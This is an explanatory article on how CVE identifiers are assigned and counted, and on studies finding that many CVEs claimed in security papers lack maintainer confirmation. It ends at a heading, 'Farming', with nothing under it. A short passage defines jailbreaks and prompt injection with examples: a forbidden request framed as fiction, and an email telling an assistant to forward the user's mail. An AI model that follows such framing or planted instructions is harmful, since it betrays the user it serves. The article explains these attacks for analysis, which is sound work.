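# Would a CVE-style registry make flaws in AI systems countable?

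## How does a software flaw get a CVE number?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has an identifier, the CVE ID, in the form CVE-year-number. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library. Each ID has a CVE record, a short published entry that names the affected product, describes the flaw and links to at least one public source about it. The MITRE Corporation, an American not-for-profit, maintains the list and the US Department of Homeland Security sponsors it, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 the list held more than 300,000 records, according to *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), a blog post by a CVE Board member for the security company runZero.

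Security teams use CVE IDs to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. Academic papers on new ways of finding bugs also often list the CVE IDs their authors obtained, as evidence that the method works on real software. People who look for flaws in AI models publish totals too, so a CVE-style registry for those flaws is an obvious idea. Whether its totals would mean anything depends on what a CVE number records in ordinary software and who assigns it.

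### A shared name and little more

The idea for CVE came from a problem in MITRE's own security work. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, described how the company's security staff used scanners, intrusion detectors and advisories from many suppliers, each with its own names for flaws. One flaw from 1991 let outsiders gain access to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, by guessing. A commercial database called it "nfs-guess", a scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about patches. Someone had to read all three descriptions to tell that they covered the same flaw.

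The vulnerabilities were also hard to count. The scanner had 13 probes for NFS problems, but its documentation cited the same 6 advisories for every one. One database returned 20 entries on NFS and another returned 4. Mann and Christey could not determine from their sources how many NFS vulnerabilities existed.

Mann and Christey proposed a single public list to which every database would link its own entries. Each database would then need only one translation table, instead of one for every other database it had to be matched with. Ten databases would need ten tables rather than 45, the result of n(n−1)/2 for n databases. Each entry would consist of a unique name and enough description to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. Mann and Christey wanted the list to connect databases "and nothing more", because every further attribute would give the participants something else to disagree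 about.

They also saw that listing flaws requires first deciding what counts as one flaw. They compared this to the classification of bears, in which zoologists once treated the California golden bear, the brown bear, the Kodiak bear and the grizzly as different species and later merged them into one. For CVE they proposed an intermediate level of detail, finer than a whole class such as "buffer overflow" (a program writing past the end of the memory it has set aside) and coarser than each individual fault in each piece of software. They took that level from common practice in existing security tools. The unit was therefore a working convention from the start, and any count of CVE IDs depends on that convention.

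CVE launched publicly in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. In the early years, a new flaw was first a "candidate" with an ID that began with CAN-, and it received the CVE- prefix only on formal acceptance. The program dropped the CAN- prefix in 2005 because every acceptance changed the ID, and vendors around the world then had to change it in their tools (CVE Program, *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in 2021). Since then, every new ID has started with CVE-, so a reader can't tell from the ID whether anyone has reviewed the entry.

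A stable number works well for identifying a flaw, so an error in it can mislead people. In 2019 a news site reported a new Windows flaw and swapped two digits, turning CVE-2019-0859 into CVE-2019-0895. In *CVE and the matter of “unique” ID numbers*, Jericho traced the wrong number through a series of other sites that had copied the story. An administrator who looked it up would have found either nothing or a different flaw. Jericho, a former member of the CVE Board and a critic of the program, argued for careful naming as strongly as its founders had.

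CVE was not designed to rate flaws. The program's FAQ page explained that CVE left out risk, impact and fixes because other databases already covered them, although the organisation that publishes a record may add a severity score. The usual score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. SecPod's *CVE*, a security vendor's help page, gives the bands as low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds to new CVE records the type of weakness, a machine-readable list of affected products and a CVSS score if one is missing. Its April 2026 guide reserves this work for flaws on the government's list of those under attack, and for flaws in software that is in federal use or that a presidential order classes as critical. A flaw can therefore have a CVE ID for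 years without anyone outside the assigning organisation judging its severity.

### From report to record

MITRE shares the work of assigning CVE IDs with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign most of them. Each CNA is an organisation that may assign IDs within a stated scope. Many are software companies or open-source projects that number flaws in their own products. Others are research firms, bug bounty companies or national response teams. The CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025), reported 469 CNAs in August 2025. Three of these were CNAs of last resort, which assign IDs for products that no other CNA covers. Organisations known as Roots supervise the CNAs, train them and settle their disputes. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) governs both CNAs and Roots, and its version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026.

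Quillon is an imaginary open-source library for opening image files. It multiplies a picture's width by its height to work out how much memory the picture needs. A researcher discovers that if these values are very large, the product exceeds the biggest number the variable can hold and wraps round to a small one. Quillon then sets aside too little memory, writes the picture past the end of it and crashes. A skilled attacker might use the overwritten memory to run code. The flaw can have the number CVE-1900-0417 because the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for examples and tests.

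The researcher would normally write to Quillon's maintainer first, in private, and agree on a date for going public once a fix is ready. (The maintainer, which the CVE Program calls the "supplier", is the person, project or company responsible for the software.) The program prescribes no disclosure policy, so these steps are a matter of custom. But it does give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the maintainer, the first chance to assign an ID. The program calls this the right of first refusal.

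Suppose that Quillon's maintainer is a CNA. Its security team reproduces the crash, agrees that it is a vulnerability, reserves an ID and gives it to the researcher. The team then writes a fix and releases it with an advisory that cites CVE-1900-0417. The advisory makes the ID public, so the maintainer should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If somebody else makes the ID public first, the maintainer should publish the record within 72 hours of noticing.

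The maintainer may also refuse to assign an ID. If the maintainer says there is no vulnerability and the flaw is still private, the researcher has to go through the CVE program's dispute procedure. Since August 2026, the researcher no longer has to do this if the maintainer accepts the flaw but declines to assign an ID. The request can then go to a CNA of last resort. MITRE says this kind of refusal is common among CNAs with a "bug bar", a threshold of risk below which they assign no IDs.

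Once the flaw is public, the maintainer has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not answer in that time, or has already announced that it will not assign an ID, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds that one does, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal. Version 4.2.0 of the rules added a requirement that CNAs offer a way to request IDs without terms that restrict assignment and publication. A CNA that does not offer one effectively waives its right of first refusal. The 72-hour limit does not apply to private reports, which the CNA need only answer "in a timely manner".

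Many smaller open-source projects are not CNAs. If Quillon is not one, the request goes to a CNA of last resort, usually MITRE. MITRE prefers requests from the maintainer, but it accepts one from the discoverer if the maintainer is unwilling or cannot be reached. The requester identifies the affected product, categorises the flaw and declares a good-faith belief that it is valid and not a duplicate. MITRE also asks for a version number, a description and a link to a public reference. A CVSS score is helpful but optional. Before publishing the record, MITRE looks, "to the extent practical", for reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists. It does not coordinate between the discoverer and the maintainer, and the CNA rules do not require it to notify a maintainer who is not a CNA.

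A research firm or a vulnerability database can also be a CNA for flaws that it finds or handles in other people's products, as long as no other CNA covers them. VulDB, one such database, describes the expected courtesy on its *CVE Numbering Authority* page. It contacts the CNA with the matching scope, asks whether that CNA accepts, rejects or disputes the report, and hands over the whole process if the CNA accepts. *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, by Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, uses "CNA of last resort" for any CNA that assigns numbers to flaws in other people's code, whereas the CVE program applies the term to only three CNAs. According to the paper, CNAs in this broader group do little or no verification of the requests they receive.

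A CVE record passes through up to three states. It is reserved when a CNA has set aside an ID but published no details. It is published when the CNA has filled in the entry, which must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw if known, and link to a public reference other than the record itself. It is rejected when the ID should no longer be used, for example because the flaw turned out not to exist or already had a number. The rejected ID stays on the list as a warning. Delays can leave an ID "reserved but public", meaning that people already cite it in advisories while the official entry is still blank. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* page invites the public to report such cases.

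"Disputed" is a tag on a published record, not a fourth state. It shows that a party, usually the maintainer, contests the record, and the CNA must add an explanation. The CVE Program has said that the tag does not determine who is right, and its podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* notes that the tag can stay on a record indefinitely. A few records carry it from the day of publication. According to the CVE Program's 2022 dispute policy, this happens when a public source shows that a bug exists but opinions differ on whether it is a vulnerability. A patch does not settle the question, since maintainers patch harmless bugs too.

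Both outcomes are rare. Of 40,480 records with a 2025 number, runZero found 1,648 rejected in early January 2026, including 1,545 that CNAs had never published. Another 120 carried the disputed tag. The number rejected after a dispute varies by year. It was 18 for records from 2025 and 82 for those from 2024, with another 105 from 2024 still under dispute. These low numbers are equally consistent with a list in good order and with a procedure so laborious that few maintainers use it. The blog post leaves both explanations open.

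### What counts as one vulnerability?

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read what should be secret, change what should stay fixed, or stop what should keep running. The second is broader and covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A bug with no security impact does not count as a vulnerability. If an oversized picture closes a drawing program on the user's own computer, the maintainer can argue that this is only an inconvenience, but if the same picture stops a web server that processes uploads from strangers, it harms availability.

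Some exclusions follow from this, and others are policy. Flooding a server with traffic does not normally count as a vulnerability, and neither does stealing the machine. Flaws that a teacher has planted in a training program get no ID, and CNAs should also exclude products that were never publicly available. A flaw in a product that no longer receives fixes should still get an ID, with a tag noting that the product is unsupported, because IDs identify vulnerabilities, not fixes. If a maintainer finds that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but a finding that none exists can still be taken to a Root.

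How many IDs a set of bugs receives depends mainly on whether they are independently fixable, meaning that a maintainer can fix one without fixing the other. CNAs should give independently fixable vulnerabilities different IDs. *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft from the CVE Program, proposed this test as a replacement for counting by type of vulnerability. Conditions that only do damage together get one ID. In the CVE Program's own example, which is exactly Quillon's problem, memory overflows only when a multiplication overflows first, so the two errors are one vulnerability.

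A flaw in code that several products share also gets one ID. If a photo viewer and a web server both contain the Quillon library, CVE-1900-0417 covers all three, however many people use them. If a rival library has the same mistake in independently written code, it should get a separate ID. If the flaw is in the image format itself, so that no program can follow the specification safely, the rules call for a single ID.

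CNAs also have instructions for doubtful cases. A CNA that cannot decide, after an honest effort, whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning an ID (rule 4.4.3), so that people have a name to use when discussing it. If it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, it should assign one ID for both (4.2.12). If it is unsure whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign separate IDs (4.2.13). A total of CVE IDs can therefore be too high, if it includes things that were never vulnerabilities, or too low, if one ID covers two flaws.

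The effect is easiest to see with crashes. Suppose an automated tool feeds Quillon millions of damaged image files, and three of them, A, B and C, make it crash.

The maintainer may find that all three files give impossible dimensions, which the program fails to check. The files crash it at different lines because the damage to memory shows up in different places. Since adding one check stops all three crashes, the three files get a single CVE ID.

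The check might instead stop the crashes from A and B but not from C. C contains a colour number that points outside the picture's palette, and Quillon uses it without checking it. Fixing that takes a second repair, and either repair works without the other, so the flaws get two CVE IDs.

In a third version, A has impossible dimensions, B has a caption longer than the space for it, and C has the bad colour number. These bugs need three separate repairs, so they get three IDs, even though they are of the same general type and the maintainer ships the repairs in one update.

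The tool reported three files and three crashes each time. Counting the vulnerabilities requires diagnosing the code, and the count is zero if none of the crashes has a security impact.

Even after diagnosis, the right number of IDs can be unclear. Quillon's maintainer might rewrite the file reader so that one routine checks every length, which would stop crashes A, B and C at once. The definition still favours three IDs, because each crash could also have been fixed separately, but a CNA that saw one missing safeguard behind all three could defend a single ID. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, a security company's blog post on version 4.0, objected that the definition of "independently fixable" is too vague to use in practice. The objection has some force, because the program itself leaves the interpretation of the term to a CNA's judgment. It is weaker for ordinary bugs like Quillon's,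 where the code usually shows which repair stops which crash.

Flaws in processor design, such as Spectre, often have a single CVE ID even though they required many separate patches in firmware, operating systems and applications, as Schloegel and colleagues point out. CNAs may also merge or split IDs after publication, so a count that was correct when a paper appeared can be wrong a year later.

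### Terms for testing and for AI flaws

The three image files came from fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Fuzzing needs little human attention once it is running, which is one reason papers on it can report bugs in bulk.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for forbidden instructions in the form of a scene from a novel, and the model might comply. In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions that come from material it reads, such as a web page or an email, rather than from the user. For example, an assistant summarising an email might find a line telling it to forward the user's other mail, and do so.

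Researchers usually report the strength of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test requests that produce the forbidden result. The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher tries 50 forbidden requests ten times each, and 60 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests. The rate is then 12% by attempts and 60% by requests.

An application-level flaw is in the software that loads, serves or connects a model. For example, a program might run hidden commands when it opens a model file, which a programmer can repair in the code much as Quillon's maintainer would. A model-level flaw is in how the trained model behaves, whichever program it runs in. If framing a request as a scene from a novel gets past the model's safeguards, there may be no single line of code to correct.

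## How sound are the CVE records claimed in fuzzing papers and other security research?

Fixing a flaw in ordinary software usually means correcting a line of code, so an outsider can check a claimed CVE ID by looking for the correction. Two studies led by Moritz Schloegel did this for academic papers. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed how fuzzing papers test their tools and traced 339 claimed IDs. Maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of the flaws. In a 2025 study of CVEs from all kinds of academic security research, Schloegel and colleagues traced 1,803 IDs and found that maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 66% of the flaws.

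### From the ID to the bug report

The official status of a CVE record is a poor guide to its quality. Schloegel and colleagues extracted all 6,506 CVE IDs in papers from the four leading security conferences between 1999 and 2024, including IDs that a paper only cites. About 94% of the records were in the published state, 14 were rejected and 45 were tagged as disputed. But a CNA can publish a record without the maintainer's agreement, so somebody has to read the bug report to find out what the maintainer thought.

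*SoK* collected 289 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, published at the same four security conferences and at three software engineering conferences. It picked 150 at random, and 59 of those claimed CVEs, 662 in total. It then drew 35 of the 59 papers at random, looked up their 339 CVE IDs, and sorted the records into four groups: fixed or acknowledged, reserved, ignored, and invalid. The invalid group covered records that a CNA had formally rejected or marked as disputed, as well as reports that the maintainer had simply called wrong.

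The 2025 study covered papers from 2020 to 2024 but left out the software engineering conferences. The researchers kept only the IDs that a paper claimed as its own findings, not those of older bugs used to test a tool. This left 304 papers. The median paper claimed three IDs, but 54 papers claimed ten or more, and two claimed 71 each.

For each ID, the researchers followed the links in the CVE record to the project's bug tracker or code. If the links were not enough, they searched the web. They then gave the record one of seven labels.

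| Label | What the researchers found | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The maintainer repaired the flaw | 1,135 | 63% |
| Confirmed | The maintainer accepted the flaw but had not repaired it | 54 | 3% |
| Reserved | The CVE record was still blank | 274 | 15% |
| Unsupported | No reaction, and the software showed no activity | 101 | 6% |
| No information | Public sources did not reveal the outcome | 161 | 9% |
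| Ignored | No reaction, although work on the software continued | 26 | 1% |
| Opposed | The maintainer denied the bug or its security impact | 52 | 3% |

Four researchers with four to six years of experience in vulnerability work labelled the records between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. At least two of them labelled each record independently, and all four discussed the records on which the labels differed. This double coding protects the result from one person's mistakes or habits.

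### How large is the doubtful share?

The share of doubtful records depends on which of the seven labels are counted. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 1,189 of the 1,803 flaws. Schloegel and colleagues report the other 614, or 34%, in their abstract as not publicly confirmed or disputed. That figure includes the 274 reserved records, which nobody outside the process can judge. Without them, 340 of 1,529 records, or 22%, lack the maintainer's agreement. The researchers use "potentially problematic" for a smaller group of 239 records, 13% of the total, that were labelled no information, ignored or opposed. Maintainers gave an explicit answer on 1,241 records and rejected 52 of them, or about 4%.

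The 22% is the fairest of these figures for judging the quality of the records, because many reserved records were new. Papers from 2024 account for 175 of the 274 reserved records, and three of those papers account for 111. The 99 from other years are harder to excuse, because a paper that describes a flaw has already made it public. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 940 of the 1,244 flaws (76%) in papers from 2020 to 2023.

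These percentages all exclude another 981 CVEs that nobody can trace, because the 57 papers claiming them give only totals, without IDs. Three papers account for 402 of them. Adding all 981 to the 1,803 lowers the share of claimed CVEs with a visible fix or confirmation from 66% to 43%.

This matches the 43% in *SoK* by coincidence, because the earlier figure covers only CVEs with IDs. Of the 339 records in that review, 145 (43%) were fixed or acknowledged, 88 (26%) reserved, 69 (20%) ignored and 37 (11%) invalid. CNAs had assigned all 88 reserved records before 2023, so none of them were new. One ID belonged to a different product from the one in the paper, probably because of a typo. Three other IDs were each claimed in more than one paper.

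Maintainers ignored reports for various reasons. In 14 of the 69 cases, the project had been abandoned for years before anyone found the bug, or it had fewer than ten stars and forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many others were crashes in mjs, a small JavaScript interpreter, or in yasm, an assembler (a program that turns low-level code into machine instructions). Nobody had updated mjs for two years, and its bug tracker was full of similar reports from fuzzers. The maintainer of yasm had moved on to other projects. Maintainers also tended to ignore memory leaks in tools like assemblers, which run briefly on the user's own computer and aren't exposed to outside attackers. They had probably judged those leaks unimportant, whereas the other projects may have had nobody to assess the reports.

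### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share 98 records, and their labels differ for only six. Both teams counted 76 of the 98 (78%) as fixed. The disagreement comes from the 241 records that only the earlier team examined, taken from papers published before 2020 or at software engineering conferences. By subtraction, maintainers had fixed 67 of those 241 (28%), and another 86 were reserved.

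Schloegel and colleagues found that 54 of the 69 ignored records came from three papers outside the scope of their own study. Leaving out those 54 would raise the 43% in *SoK* to 51%. The earlier team also counted duplicates as invalid, while the later team counted a duplicate as fixed if a fix existed. This mattered less, since differences in method explain only three of the six conflicting labels.

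The 2025 study includes 82 fuzzing papers with 694 claimed CVEs. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 476 of those (69%), slightly better than the average for all topics, so fuzzing itself does not explain the gap.

A percentage calculated across all records mostly reflects the papers that claim the most IDs. In *SoK*, 18 of the 35 papers claimed only flaws that maintainers had fixed. Those papers claimed 67 IDs, an average of fewer than four each. The other 17 papers claimed 272 IDs, an average of 16 each, and maintainers had fixed 76 of them, or 28%. Part of this difference arises because a short list is more likely than a long one to contain only fixed flaws. Still, the overall percentage can vary a lot between random samples of 35 papers when a few papers contribute dozens of IDs each.

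Schloegel and colleagues conclude that the high number of questionable CVEs in the earlier review does not generalise. Their larger study supports this for the leading security conferences, but it has no data on software engineering conferences, where some of the weaker material came from.

### Six IDs for one bug

A CVE record that has been traced to a fix may share that fix with other records. The clearest example in *SoK* comes from the paper on MemLock, a fuzzing tool that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. The paper reported 26 CVEs, but six of them, CVE-2020-36370 to CVE-2020-36375, refer to the same bug in mjs.

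The descriptions in these records differ by little more than one word. The first record, OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-36370* (2021), reports a stack overflow in a function named parse_unary, and the last, faster.cz's *CVE-2020-36375* (2021), reports one in parse_equality. Both link to bug report 136 in the mjs tracker. Two of the records in between, OSV's *CVE-2020-36373* (2021) and *CVE-2020-36374* (2021), name parse_shifts and parse_comparison respectively.

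These functions call one another to read an expression. An interpreter typically has one function for equality tests, which calls another for comparisons, and so on down to single values. Each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. A file with very deep nesting uses it all up, and the program crashes in whichever function is running at that moment. The six IDs name different functions on the call stack, which is the list of functions in progress when the program crashes. A single limit on nesting depth would presumably prevent all six crashes, so they should share one ID under the CVE program's test of independent fixability.

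The maintainers of mjs never acknowledged the bug, but according to MemLock's website, maintainers had patched 12 of the tool's 17 CVEs from MITRE when the page was written. The website's total is lower than the 26 in the review, probably because it is older.

The *SoK* team also reran MemLock. On three test programs, the team traced the crashes to their causes and found that MemLock had located three bugs, while AFL, an older and simpler fuzzer, had located four. Yet MemLock had reported far more "unique crashes". AFL and tools built on it count a crash as unique if the program reached it by a new route through its code, so one bug can produce many unique crashes. On a fourth program, flex, the claimed crashes appeared only when the team lowered the stack limit. The original MemLock experiments had also lowered it, but the paper didn't mention this.

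Schloegel and colleagues also found redundant IDs. In some cases, one code change fixed two crashes that had separate IDs. In others, a programmer had copied faulty code to a few lines away, and each copy had its own ID. They counted such records as fixed unless the maintainer objected. The 1,135 fixed records therefore represent fewer than 1,135 separate bugs, though they did not estimate how many fewer.

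### Agreement depends on who assigned the ID

The CNA that assigned a reserved ID is not public, so Schloegel and colleagues could compare the assigning organisations only for the other 1,529 records. In this table, an "ordinary CNA" assigns IDs only to flaws in its own products, while all the others can also assign them to flaws in other people's code.

| Assigner | Records | Fixed or confirmed | Unsupported | No information | Ignored | Opposed |
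|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNAs | 505 | 499 (99%) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| MITRE | 626 | 408 (65%) | 19 | 142 | 21 | 36 |
| Snyk | 133 | 72 (54%) | 51 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Red Hat | 74 | 68 (92%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| VulDB | 43 | 0 (0%) | 31 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Others that number outside code | 148 | 142 (96%) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The 99% for ordinary CNAs is partly true by definition. When a company assigns a CVE ID to a flaw in its own product, it has already agreed that the flaw exists, and it can disagree only by changing its mind. That happened three times, at ARM, Zephyr and Android. Readers can still take an ID from an ordinary CNA, but not one from MITRE, as a sign that the maintainer accepted the flaw.

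MITRE's 65% is not a reliable measure of how careful it is either. As a CNA of last resort, it often deals with small projects that have nobody to answer a bug report. It also accounts for 142 of the 161 records without information. MITRE requires a public reference, but the reference doesn't have to include the maintainer's response. For some records, the only link connected with the manufacturer led to its online shop. Without those 142 records, maintainers had fixed or confirmed 84% of MITRE's remaining records.

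Assigning CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code does not always produce weak records. Maintainers agreed with records from the last group in the table, which includes GitHub and GitLab, almost as often as with those from ordinary CNAs. By contrast, none of VulDB's 43 records led to a fix or a confirmation, and 31 concerned unsupported software.

### Where the opposed records come from

Maintainers rarely oppose the CVE records claimed in research, and most of the records they do oppose come from papers that set out to find bugs. In the 2025 study, fuzzing papers account for 31 of the 52 opposed records. Maintainers opposed 4.5% of the CVEs claimed in fuzzing papers and 1.9% of those in all other papers. Among the larger topics, kernel security, which concerns the core of operating systems, had the best results, with 54 of 55 flaws fixed and one opposed.

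Schloegel and colleagues also looked for papers whose number of opposed or uncertain records was more than three standard deviations above the average. Four papers passed that threshold for opposed records, and together they hold 20 of the 52. The researchers did not name these papers because they wanted to discuss a common practice without blaming individuals, and because a dubious CVE can have an innocent explanation.

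The paper labelled Opposed-2 claimed ten CVEs, and maintainers disputed three. In one case, the developers could not reproduce the fault, and the reporter gave no further evidence. In another, the reporter closed the issue after a developer denied that the program released the same memory twice. In the third, the developers did not regard the crash as a vulnerability. The paper still listed all three CVEs, although the discussions had ended by early 2022 and it could not have been submitted before that summer. Of the other seven, maintainers had fixed one and ignored two, and four concerned unsupported software.

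Opposed-3, a larger case, reported 79 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 internet-connected devices and received 61 CVEs. The vendors fixed none of the 61. They opposed five because an attacker would first have to log in, in some cases as an administrator. They confirmed 15 but said they would not release updates because they were retiring the products. Another 32 were in products whose support had ended between 2013 and 2019, and the vendors never replied about them. The researchers found no information on the remaining nine.

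The CVE program's rules allow IDs for unsupported products, so those 32 records may be proper. The owner of an old device might want to know about them. But they are weak evidence of practical impact if the manufacturer last updated the software in 2013 and the paper appeared eleven years later. A second outlier, Uncertain-4, claimed 71 CVEs, 37 of them for unsupported projects. These two papers account for 69 of the study's 101 records for unsupported software.

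Authors can also overstate their findings without a CVE. *SoK* describes a 2021 paper on SoFi, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. The paper listed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of major browsers, but the browser developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the conference's submission deadline. SoFi did find confirmed flaws in other programs. The *SoK* team assumes that the authors had blanked out the bug report numbers, as is usual in anonymous submissions, so that reviewers could not look them up.

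### What a maintainer's reaction leaves open

Both teams judged each flaw by the maintainer's reaction, and neither set out to check independently whether it was exploitable. Maintainers can accept an invalid report or reject a valid one. Schloegel and colleagues acknowledge that they are generally not in a position to judge whether a report describes a valid security bug.

A fix can make a CVE record look sounder than it is. For CVE-2020-20665, the reporter posted output from a tool that detects memory leaks and claimed that the output also showed a more serious error. The maintainer fixed the leak but rejected the claim about the other error. The bug received a CVE ID and a paper claimed it, although the reporter had never called it a vulnerability. Some fixes are not made in response to the report. For two of the fixed CVEs in the paper Opposed-1, a maintainer only guessed that an earlier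 change had already solved the problem.

Maintainers can also accept that a flaw is real and still not want an ID for it. The maintainer of a parsing library thanked the researchers who had privately reported a way to slow it down, and patched it. According to the patch notes, the flaw would not get a CVE. The flaw got one anyway, CVE-2021-29060, and appeared in a paper. Whether this is a bad record depends on whether maintainers should have the final say over IDs, which is a separate question from whether the flaw was real.

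Conversely, a maintainer who never answers a report may still have fixed the flaw. In the blog post *Why I stopped fuzzing research* (2020), a developer who ran an automated fuzzing project complains that maintainers without a bug tracker mostly left emails unanswered and fixed the flaws quietly. An outsider who did not know the code could then struggle to find the relevant change. This may have happened with some of the 161 records without information. A vendor might also oppose a valid report to protect its reputation. The 22% figure for doubtful records could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share that are invalid, and neither study has the data to show which.

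### Thousands of bugs and 98 CVE records

Neither study could count vulnerabilities that never received a CVE ID. The best evidence on those comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. When it finds a fault, the service checks for duplicates, reduces the input to the smallest version that still triggers the fault, and sends the project a private report. Later it runs the input again to verify the fix. The faults it counts have therefore been through checks that the CVEs listed in a paper may not have.

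Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), analysed 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. They found CVE records that linked to an OSS-Fuzz report for 98 of the bugs, or 0.4%. Their search missed any record without such a link, and it could also have included CVEs that outsiders requested after finding the same bug themselves. Even so, the 82 fuzzing papers in the 2025 study claimed seven times as many CVEs.

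Most OSS-Fuzz bugs probably did not need a CVE ID. About half mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory, which often has little effect on security. But few of the dangerous faults had IDs either. OSS-Fuzz reported 438 faults like Quillon's, in which a program wrote past the end of its allotted memory, and Ding and Le Goues linked 40 of them (9%) to CVE records.

Despite the missing IDs, maintainers had fixed 78% of all the bugs in the data, half of those within about five days. In the 2025 study, 63% of the flaws with CVEs had been fixed. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because projects choose to join OSS-Fuzz and write test code for it, whereas many maintainers in the academic sample had not asked anyone to test their software. Still, the comparison shows that a bug can be real and important enough to fix without being on the CVE list.

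Gaynor (2019), who had helped several projects join OSS-Fuzz, reported in *Thousands of vulnerabilities, almost no CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, that the service had found nearly 3,000 bugs it classed as security issues, and that very few had CVEs. Gaynor suggested three causes: the difficulty of getting an ID, the number of bugs, and the lack of a human reporter who wanted the credit. Friesenhahn (2019) replied that many of these "security" bugs were worth fixing but did not merit a CVE. For example, OSS-Fuzz would report a heap overflow when a program read a single byte too many, although this was unlikely to do any harm. Wheeler (2019) agreed that many bugs are not vulnerabilities, but thought that plenty of real vulnerabilities clearly lacked IDs. Wheeler added that this matters because many organisations install an update quickly only if the old version has a CVE.

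The disagreement is hard to settle from the bug reports alone. Biggers (2020), a Linux kernel developer writing about a different fuzzing project, explained that fuzzing easily finds many bugs whose security impact is usually unclear. A bug gets a CVE only if somebody analyses it and requests one.

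## Why are weak CVE records made, and why do they stay?

People who request CVE IDs often benefit from getting them. A researcher, for example, may want evidence for a paper or a line on a CV. The organisation that assigns the ID often cannot check the flaw and loses little if it makes a mistake. The software's maintainer could check it, but may not hear of the record until it is published, and then has to argue for its removal.

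### What a CVE is worth to authors and reviewers

Schloegel and colleagues found that 18.7% of papers at the four leading security conferences mentioned a CVE in 2020–2024, up from 10.7% in 2010–2014. Researchers claimed 174 CVEs as their own findings in papers from 2020 and 559 in papers from 2024. The team also surveyed 103 people in the field in early 2024 to learn what researchers think a CVE means.

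The researchers drew 200 names at random from the conferences' 2023 program committees, which decide which papers to accept. They asked them to answer the survey anonymously and pass it on to their research groups. Of those who answered, 68 were professors, and about half had requested a CVE themselves. The researchers give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But people with strong views on CVEs may have been more likely to answer, and some answers may have come from colleagues of the original 200.

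Nearly all respondents (95%) knew that a CVE's main purpose is to identify a vulnerability. But 54% wrongly believed that somebody must verify the flaw before it gets an ID, and 21 people agreed that a CVE means the flaw has a high real-world impact. Almost half did not know that a published record shows which CNA assigned it, although this is a quick clue to whether the maintainer agreed.

As authors, 71% of respondents said they try to obtain CVEs for the vulnerabilities they discover, and 76% thought CVEs help show practical relevance. About a third (35%) had seen reviewers ask for CVEs when a paper claimed none. One of them wrote that the reviewers wanted proof of security relevance, or CVEs as a stand-in for it, and added, "We learned our lesson". Among the 50 who had published papers with CVEs of their own, 48% believed the CVEs had helped with acceptance and 16% did not. This belief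 was more common among those who thought CVEs are verified.

The survey also included a small experiment on bias, before the respondents knew what it was about. Each respondent read part of an invented abstract, which said that a new technique had found either "several CVEs" or "several vulnerabilities". The two groups' ratings of the paper's real-world impact did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also tested only whether "CVE" impresses reviewers more than "vulnerability" does, not whether a long list of CVEs makes up for weak evidence elsewhere in a paper.

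When asked directly about CVEs, 68% of reviewers said CVEs improve their impression of a paper, and 38% said they actively look for them. If a paper has four reviewers with independent opinions, the chance that CVEs improve at least one reviewer's impression is 1 − 0.32⁴, or 99%. Yet 67% of respondents thought CVEs should not affect acceptance, and 10% thought they should. CVEs also came last among the six ways to demonstrate real-world impact that the survey listed. Of 102 respondents, 45 agreed with using CVEs, compared with 98 for testing on popular real-world software.

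Some published reviews do mention CVEs. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four conferences, publishes a short summary of why it accepted each paper. In 2024 it accepted 19 papers that claimed CVEs, and the summaries for at least five of them gave the CVEs as a reason. Schloegel and colleagues had no access to the reviewers' discussions, so they couldn't check whether the committee would have accepted those five anyway.

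Reviewers also have trouble checking the CVEs in a submitted paper. Under the symposium's 2025 call for papers, authors were to leave out full CVE identifiers, because an ID can reveal who reported the flaw and so who wrote the paper. A reviewer may then read that a tool found ten CVEs but be unable to look up whether the records are disputed or the flaws were fixed.

### Farming

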